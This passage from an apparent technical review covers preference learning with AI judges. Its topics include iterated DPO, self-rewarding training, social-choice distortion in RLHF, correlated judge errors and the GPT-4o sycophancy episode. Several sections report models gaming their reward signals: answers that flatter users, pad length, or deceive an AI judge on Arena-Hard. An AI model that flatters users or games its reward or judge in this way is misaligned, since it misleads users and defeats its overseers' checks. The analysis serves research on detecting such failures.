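which is what a single round with $\beta/T$ would produce. In effect, the developer keeps weakening the KL penalty without touching its setting.

Suppose the policy starts out padding 20% of its answers, and the judge prefers a padded answer to an equally good plain one 55% of the time. This preference corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. With $\beta$ at 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of padding by about 2.7.

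| After round | Previous policy as reference | First model kept as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 65% | 41% |
| 3 | 84% | 41% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% |

Keeping the first reference model stops the growth because the optimum is the same in every round, however many new pairs the judge labels. It also stops real improvements from compounding, since they enter the formula the same way the bias does. Random errors matter less whichever reference model is used. If they are independent from round to round, their total effect on the log-odds grows only with the square root of $T$, while the effect of a constant bias grows in proportion to $T$.

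Real training rarely reaches the optimum, but answers did get longer in an early experiment that updated the reference model each round. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. They then ran DPO on its best and worst answers, and repeated the process with the new model. Over two rounds of DPO, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, while its average answer more than doubled in length. The win rates were not corrected for length, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better answers.

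Such gains also tend to level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the plateau to training that improves a model's answers but not its judging. When it trained the judging as well and controlled for answer length, Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that over repeated rounds of self-improvement, models scored higher on reasoning benchmarks but gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

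*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), by Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Google, reports good results with a separate judge and a fixed reference model. The judge, a larger model, labelled each new pair of responses as soon as the policy wrote it. In a four-way comparison on summaries with ordinary DPO, RLHF and RLAIF, human raters chose the resulting policy's output 58% of the time. That is better evidence than an AI judge's win rate, although the raters may share some of the judge's biases.

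### Self-generated rewards against correct answers

A model that rewards itself has no outside source of correction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, measured the harm this does in a single run of reinforcement learning, without DPO. They compared a reward for correct answers with two rewards that a model can produce alone: agreement with the majority of its own answers, and confidence, meaning that the model spreads its probability over fewer options.

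| Model and test | Before | Correct answers | Own majority | Own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths (MATH500) | 40.8% | 71.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rule-based operations | 27.2% | 82.4% | 56.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, logic puzzles (SynLogic) | 1.5% | 42.6% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic puzzles (SynLogic) | 0.8% | 21.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Training on self-generated rewards worked nearly as well as training on correct answers in maths, which Qwen was already good at, but taught it almost nothing on the logic puzzles. This is what one would expect from a majority vote, which rewards a wrong answer if it is the model's most common one.

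Even the maths result is less impressive than it looks. Random rewards produced more than half of the full gain, raising Qwen's score to 57.5%. Much of the improvement therefore needed no information about which answers were right. Qwen could also complete many of these problems word for word from a partial prompt, which suggests that it had seen them during pretraining. It showed no sign of having seen the rule-based operations, and on those the self-generated rewards helped but fell well short.

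This means more rounds of self-rewarding training can bring out knowledge a model already partly has, but can't be relied on to correct its judgments on matters beyond its competence.

### How the flaws of the two changes combine

Olmo 3's full increase in sycophancy required both answer pairs from two models that differed in a consistent way and a training method, DPO, that learns from the differences within each pair. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of that increase, as did DPO on pairs that GPT-4.1 had chosen from many models' answers.

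It is less clear whether the missing reward model caused the sycophancy. The formula from Bayes' rule applies to any method that fits the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model trained on the size-rule pairs should also learn to favour sycophancy. Blank and colleagues tried six alternatives to DPO. All produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, but none used a separate reward model with reinforcement learning.

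AI labels and DPO more clearly worsen each other's problems when an AI judge's labels are unanimous, because DPO has no moderately trained reward model to soften those labels.

DPO on fixed pairs offsets one weakness of AI judges, because the policy cannot exploit them during training. Olmo 3's last stage lacks this protection, since Qwen3 32B scores newly generated chat answers and there is no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues report that mixing chat with maths, code and precise instruction-following tasks helped to limit over-optimisation. The 7B model's AlpacaEval 2 score still fell from 43.3% to 40.9% during that stage, while its maths scores rose sharply.

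## Whose preferences survive when people disagree

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. The table shows how much each group values each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

B is better on average. But if each user compares the two answers once and picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy for both RLHF and DPO gives A 98% of the time. The average value of the answers falls from 0.53 under the reference model to 0.40 under the optimal policy, although every label is accurate.

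The labels show how many people prefer each answer, but not how much they care. A 60–40 split in favor of answer A would look the same even if the 60% loved A and the 40% hardly minded. More labels of this kind don't add the missing information, so this is an inherited limit.

### What mistakes reveal

Real people don't always pick their favourite, and this turns out to help. Suppose person $i$ values answer $y$ at $u_i(y)$ and chooses between A and B with probability

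$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(A) - u_i(B))\big)$$

where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With $\eta = 5$, users who slightly prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B pick B 98% of the time. A now wins just 38% of all comparisons, so B gets the higher score. Once $\eta$ exceeds about 16, people are reliable enough that A wins again.

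Random error is therefore the only sign of how strongly raters feel in a set of single comparisons. A developer who asks each rater the same question several times and keeps only the majority answer gets cleaner labels but loses that information.

Asking each person about more than one pair gives better information about disagreement. With one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of preferences, under some assumptions about its structure. The time a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. The standard DPO loss would use neither kind of information, because it treats every pair separately and ignores who labelled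 it.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic version of the problem. A company uses its customers' feedback to train a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they badly need.

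A customer's income is hidden context here, meaning that it affects the label but the reward model never sees it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels, and every pair of answers compared equally often, a flexible reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is an 18th-century voting rule. With $m$ answers, the count for answer $y$ is its average share of the vote against each of the others:

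$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

When answers are ranked by their average win rate, the ranking depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 40% prefer B to A, and everyone picks the answer they prefer in each comparison. The developer then adds B′, a slightly clumsier version of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, B′, and the 40% rank them B, B′, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, for an average of 70%, so it overtakes A even though nobody has changed their mind about the two. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common in generated text, and describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

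Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If A's supporters pretended to prefer B′ to B, A would return to first place.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people reliably pick their favourites, no method can always recover how much people value each answer on average, even from unlimited comparisons. Ordinary preference learning does rank answers by average value if people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, but the 60/40 case doesn't meet that condition.

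Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness comparisons with harmlessness comparisons. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. However, the disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from groups of people with different values.

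### How much value training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as

$$\max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{highest average value of any allowed policy}}{\text{average value of the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get half the value they might have had. The allowed policies are those within a set KL divergence of the reference model. Gölz and colleagues assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the formula with $\eta$. They then prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

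$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is 1.08 when $\eta$ is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5.0 when it is 10. Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and there is a long list of answers. About 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the labels can't be used to identify the special answer, even though its average value is 2.5 times that of any other. The minority cares 100 times as much as the majority, but its choice probabilities are only about 40 times as far from 50%.

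| Method | Policy free to leave the reference model | Policy kept close to it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$ for large $\eta$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| Best possible guarantee | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |

RLHF and DPO share a row because the analysis lets the policy express any distribution. Their exponential loss can arise when the policy has to choose between two answers that people rarely compared with each other. Here is an example of the kind Gölz and colleagues use, again with $\eta = 5$:

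| | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

The reference model almost never gives Z, and the KL limit keeps the policy from giving it much more often, so the policy mostly has to choose between X and Y. On average, X is worth nearly eight times as much to users as Y. But almost every comparison in the data is against Z, and Y wins 3.1% of its comparisons with Z while X wins 3.0%, because the few people who love Y nearly always pick it. Y therefore gets the higher score, and RLHF trains the policy to give it. In a similar example with $\eta = 10$, RLHF reduces the value users get by a factor of 500.

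Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, does without scores. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other allowed policy:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the example, people choose X over Y 71% of the time, so Nash learning picks X. Its general guarantee follows from one inequality. For any values $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

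$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac{u}{4} - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12}{\eta}$$

Let $u$ be the value of the Nash policy's answer and $v$ the value of an answer from the best allowed policy. Averaged over people and answers, the left side can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The Nash policy's average value is therefore at least $4\ell$ times the best policy's, so its distortion is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which is the unavoidable distortion.

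However, Nash learning would not help the 40% who prefer B. If people reliably pick their favourites, A wins 60% of direct comparisons, and a Nash policy that can always give A will do so.

### The case for RLHF

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The 2026 paper traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. In the example with X, Y and Z, nearly every comparison involved an answer that the model almost never wrote.

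Let $M$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of this mismatch. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion of RLHF grows roughly in proportion to $\eta M$. A mismatch of 100 to 1 gives $M \approx 4.6$, and a mismatch of 10,000 to 1 only doubles $M$. If the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and leave the matched case open, while Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and clip the rewards to prevent extreme scores. Oko and colleagues' guarantee doesn't automatically cover ordinary DPO, which has no separate reward to clip. The guarantee also supports comparing answers from the reference model rather than using public datasets of other models' answers, as DPO's derivation does.

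Even the best guarantee leaves a large loss if $\eta$ is large, and we have little evidence of how large it is. People in the small ChatGPT-history test repeated their choices 68% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if they picked their favourite about 80% of the time. If the answers typically differed in value by a fifth of the scale, $\eta$ would be about 7 and the unavoidable distortion about 3.5. That distortion is a worst case, and most populations would lose less.

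A good average can also hide a bad result for one group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore analyses how each participant or group contributes to the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups. Their alternative lets the policy treat users differently according to their groups, which can overlap. In the 60/40 case, giving each group its favourite would raise the average value to 0.72, more than any single answer can achieve.

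Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The developer has to know which groups matter and who belongs to them. If a group is half the size, the same guarantee requires about twice as many comparisons overall.

### When one judge replaces many raters

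If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, but an AI judge always picks A, the data contain no preferences for B before training begins. The table shows how often the optimal policy then gives A if the reference model gives each answer half the time.

| Source of the labels | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| People, 60% for A | 60% | 98% |
| AI judge, 95% probability for A | 95% | Over 99.9% |
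| AI judge, A every time | 100% | 100% |

Heavy optimisation can erase the minority's preferences even when the labels come from humans. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this preference collapse and proposes a different penalty, which makes the policy match the reward model's preference probabilities. This would preserve the 60–40 split if the reward model were trained on human labels, but with an AI judge's labels it would preserve only how confident the judge was.

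An AI judge that perfectly predicted the majority would also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that training on majority-vote labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example with the clumsier copy of B, A beats both B and B′ and ranks first again. This ranking is harder to distort with duplicates, but a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

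Developers might avoid this by asking the judge to predict how people's opinions are distributed. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts are. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the points on a five-point scale with the ratings given by different groups of people, and scored the match from 0 to 1.

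With no demographic information in the prompt, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The base-model gap is like moving more than a third of the probability one step along the scale. There was almost no gap between men and women.

Telling the judge whose views to represent often made its predictions worse. It moved them closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. For one Reddit comment about laws restricting women, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% when asked to answer as a woman. Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose that rating, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Groups this small make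 any single comparison noisy, but the overall pattern held when the researchers controlled for group size and the spread of ratings.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar tendency in models' answers to questions about what counts as reasonable in law. Every model family responded more like men, white people, older people and people with more education than like their counterparts. The effect was rarely strong on any one question and appeared mainly when the study combined many questions.

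Neither study had its AI judges compare chatbot answers, so the size of the effect on preference labels is unknown. Human raters may also be unrepresentative. InstructGPT, for example, relied on about 40 contractors. But a developer can recruit different people, and prompting the AI judges to answer as those people would was not a reliable substitute.

### Labels as instructions, evidence or votes

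Whether losing the 40% is a flaw depends on what the labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles: labels can extend the designer's own judgment to new cases, provide evidence, or carry authority because of whom the raters represent. Evidence about a fact calls for different treatment from evidence about what a community thinks.

| What the label is | Who should give it | What to do with a 60–40 split |
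|---|---|---|
| A stand-in for the designer's judgment | People who judge as the designer would | Treat it as noise around the designer's view |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Usually accept the majority answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the proportions |
| An exercise of authority | A random, representative group | Apply a fair rule, perhaps with protection for minorities |

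Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row, partly because OpenAI's researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Selecting for agreement is a sensible way to find stand-ins for the researchers, but it would defeat the purpose of a representative group. Coyne also warns that a company might claim its raters speak for the public while keeping control itself, and so appear to share responsibility that it still holds.

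One set of labels can't serve all these roles well. Coyne recommends separate pipelines, with designers deciding on tone, experts checking medical doses, community views settling what is offensive, and a representative group deciding how to handle political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

### Moving the disagreement into a constitution

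The drafters of a constitution can write that a large benefit to a few people outweighs a minor annoyance to many, which single comparisons can't express. A judge that follows this principle would include the Pell Grant.

But principles conflict too, and Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution moves the problem of combining preferences up one level, to the principles themselves. In the Pell Grant case, "give most users what they want" favours leaving the grant out, while "never withhold information that someone badly needs" favours including it. Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random for each comparison, so each side's influence would depend on how many principles supported it. A value that appeared in five differently worded principles would count five times as often as one that appeared once, much as near-duplicate answers distort a Borda count.

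Coyne describes the original form of Constitutional AI as a mixture of the designers' judgment and evidence about what words such as "harmful" mean. The principles represent the designers' judgment, and the evidence comes from the judge model's interpretation of those principles, which draws on its pretraining text. Nobody involved has the authority to represent the public.

In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles instead of the developer. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model this way in 2023, using input from about 1,000 Americans. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the developer's own principles and did equally well on language and maths tests. This shows that public drafting can work in practice, but lower measured bias does not establish legitimacy, and users in other countries had no say.

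The public also chose only the principles, and a model still applied them. People can agree that answers should not be offensive but disagree about which answers are, and the judgments of a model like those Occhipinti and colleagues tested would tend to match those of White, college-educated readers. Broadly worded principles are easier to agree on but leave more for the judge to decide. A drafting group could leave the judge less discretion by also voting on worked examples, but those votes would again be comparisons that someone has to combine.

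## How to check that the preference signal is still faithful

When one AI judge labels the training data and a related one scores the result, the evaluation can't reveal an error that both of them make. Suppose the first judge learned mostly from text that calls Jacob Zuma the president of South Africa, so it prefers answers that name him. A policy trained on its labels learns to name him too. If the second judge learned from similar text, it will also prefer those answers, and the measured win rate will rise.

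*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), which describes a model that ranks products for online shoppers, roughly measures this effect. Three families of AI judges decided the benchmark's correct answers, and two of them had also labelled the training data. The larger version's lead shrank from 5.2 to 2.9 points on pairs that the third family had helped to decide. The other two families may also have voted on those pairs, so the remaining lead could still include some shared error. Li and colleagues found that a judge's bias towards models trained on its own text grew with the share of that text in the training data.

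### Judges from different companies

The obvious remedy is to evaluate with a judge from another developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how independent such judges are. They compared the judges' verdicts with trusted labels and calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

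$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges would. The table shows results on 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
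| All of these | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors, though in that study having the same developer increased the overlap.

Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the trusted labels. Suppose three judges make independent errors on 5% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are wrong. All three judges will usually disagree with a wrong label, so their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.40 even though they are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed their result for the small models, but the effect would be much larger for judges that are rarely wrong.

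A more varied panel isn't necessarily more accurate. In the table, adding weaker judges made the panel's errors more independent but made its majority vote less accurate than that of the best three judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that the best single judge outperformed the panel, and that shared errors severely limited the panel's ability to reproduce human disagreement.

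When judges share errors, results also look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one set of answers to another. For one type of prompt, the result was significant in 79% of draws when every vote counted as a separate observation, but in only 52% when each pair counted once. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which errors the judges share.

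### What each yardstick can miss

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out human labels | Whether a judge or reward model picks the answers that people picked | Biases of those people, and errors on answers the policy only learns to write later |
| Reward-model benchmarks | Whether it picks the best of several prepared answers | Errors that only training will bring out |
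| AI-judged win rates | How often a judge prefers the trained policy's answers | Errors the judge shares with the source of the labels, and answers that deceive it |
| Human panels | How often people prefer those answers | Mistakes people can't detect in the time they have, and harm that builds up over months |
| Checkable tasks | How often answers are correct | Tone, sycophancy and anything else that no program can check |

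A published win rate from an AI judge is weak evidence about a model trained with AI feedback unless people or programs have also checked the model's answers. Li and colleagues report that the AI judge's rankings on Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.967 with rankings from human votes. But that figure comes from comparing existing models, and it may not hold for a policy trained against a similar judge. Liu and colleagues found that some policies trained this way score highly on Arena-Hard with answers that deceive its judge.

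The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns developers never to evaluate a policy only with the reward model used to train it. It recommends adding held-out human preferences, other reward models, adversarial prompts or factual checks.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, because testing it in a full training run is expensive. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works. Their benchmark mostly asks a reward model to find the one good answer among four. They first tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

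The scores were much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. Best-of-16 sampling resembles the benchmark, since both involve choosing among a few finished answers. Reinforcement learning changes which answers the policy writes, so the policy can produce answers on which nobody has tested the reward model.

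More recent studies have found similar results. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's improvement, as measured by another reward model, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score. For reward models meant to capture individual tastes, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 between scores on three benchmarks and results after PPO.

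Shang and colleagues explain why a reward model's accuracy can mislead. An error about an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training, and an error can even help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out writing the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. With correct rewards, the policy first settles on the mediocre answer and takes a long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one, but a benchmark would still count the score as an error. When they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore some harmless errors, its predictions usually improved, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

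A judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point, yet the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example of a mismatch, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to use bullet points without being sympathetic.

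When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasoning also matched a reference explanation, the correlation between the judges' accuracy and the policies' performance rose from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. This result comes from only a handful of judges, and Lai and colleagues had trained some of them to do well on this measure. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasoning matched them. The method can't be used with an ordinary reward model, which gives no reasons.

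Another approach is to test a reward model on the policy's own answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict what will happen when a developer changes the reward model partway through training. If $q$ is some property of an answer and $\Delta r$ is the change in its reward, the property should change by about

$$\Delta q \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(q, \Delta r)\big]$$

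The covariance is computed over the policy's answers to each prompt, then averaged across prompts. $\kappa$ depends on how long training runs and on its settings. For example, if the new reward model raises the scores of longer answers, the policy's answers should get longer.

Before running 54 training runs with a small policy, Wang and colleagues predicted how the changes would rank by their effect on the gap between the training reward and a gold standard of two stronger reward models. The predicted ranking was nearly right for the first 30 steps, with a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed for changes the researchers designed as tests, though it held for three realistic upgrades of the reward model. A check made before training can therefore go out of date within a few hundred steps.

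### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Checks based on human feedback can also fail, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI could see a problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

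OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several others used to train ChatGPT's models. Such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

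Before release, the automated evaluations raised no serious concerns, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks also didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the positive results against the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

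In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and more guardrails for honesty. It also admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who rates one reply can enjoy the flattery without seeing what months of it would do.

The evaluation was circular even though its signals came from people. The thumbs ratings and the user trial both measured what users liked in the moment, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a bias the ratings had introduced. The experts' impressions were more independent, but too vague to outweigh the numbers. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good. The new test should catch a repeat of this failure, but other unwanted behaviour that nobody has thought to test for could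 still go unnoticed.

### Tracking agreement with experts during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) checked the training signal against an expert's judgment throughout reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy wrote several answers, and both the training judge and the expert scored them. Ye and Benton calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores for each prompt, then averaged it over prompts. For example, if the judge gives three answers 60, 70 and 80 and the expert gives them 50, 70 and 60, the correlation is 0.5. Only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter, because the training algorithm learns from those.

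In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the judge and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment experiments, with Haiku as the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The judge's agreement with the expert fell during training, and it fell faster when the judge was easier to exploit.

Ye and Benton then tried to restore agreement by showing the judge the expert's written critiques of the policy's latest answers. The table shows each method's improvement as a percentage of what the policy gained when the expert scored every training answer, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings.

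| How the judge learned from the expert | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on few critiques | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on many critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

New instructions helped at first with the stories, but after a few hundred training steps they generally could not restore agreement to its original level. Fine-tuning on fresh critiques raised agreement sharply each time. The explanations mattered as well as the scores, since when the judge learned only the expert's scores, each update restored agreement but the policy began to over-optimise again within 200 steps.

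The correlation is an imperfect warning sign because it sometimes stayed positive while the expert's scores were falling. This may be because policies can fail suddenly, for example by starting to produce answers that are incoherent or far too long. In the experiments with new instructions, the researchers therefore also had the expert grade about 100 answers every 50 steps, and stopped training when the scores dropped. Stopping promptly matters because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

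These checks would take a lot of expert time. Measuring the correlation reliably takes about 1,000 gradings. The fine-tuning method that needed the least expert work for stories used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps. If a person needed 15 minutes to read and critique a story, the first batch alone would take 750 hours. Ye and Benton used a stronger AI model as the expert, so they did not test how well the method works with people, who may be less consistent. Using an AI expert in practice would also bring back the original problem, because it could share the judge's errors.

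### An experiment that would settle more

No experiment has yet compared human and AI labels under both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, and then had experts check the answers carefully. Such an experiment would need four policies, one for each combination of label source and training method. All four should start from the same model and use the same prompts and pairs of answers. The human raters and the AI judge should receive the same instructions, since different instructions made the comparison in *Constitutional AI* hard to interpret. Each policy should be trained several times, because repeated runs can give different results.

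Experts would then grade the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. They would need search tools, a way to run code, and enough time to check claims. The prompts should include questions that ordinary raters can't answer reliably, questions that contain a user's false belief, and questions on which people reasonably disagree. For questions of the last kind, experts should record which views an answer leaves out, since there may be no correct answer to grade against.

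If both policies trained on AI labels flattered users less than both trained on human labels, the difference would come from the labels. If DPO did worse with both kinds of label, it would come from the training method. If DPO did worse only with AI labels, it would come from the combination, as one would expect if the judge's unanimous labels made DPO overconfident. Repeating the experiment with twice as many labels would help identify inherited flaws, because more labels should not reduce them.

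AI judges should also score the same answers. One should be the judge that labelled the training data, and the others should follow the rule in *CoEval* (2026) that no judge scores a model from its own family. If the labelling judge favoured the policies trained on its labels more than the experts did, the difference would measure how much circular evaluation inflates the results.

The cost would be manageable. If about half of the answers are correct, experts would have to grade about 800 answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between human and AI labels, averaged over the two training methods. At 20 minutes per answer, that is just under 1,100 hours, or about $110,000 at $100 an hour. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs more than four times as much. Detecting a 5-point difference in how much each kind of label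 harms DPO would require grading about four times as many answers.
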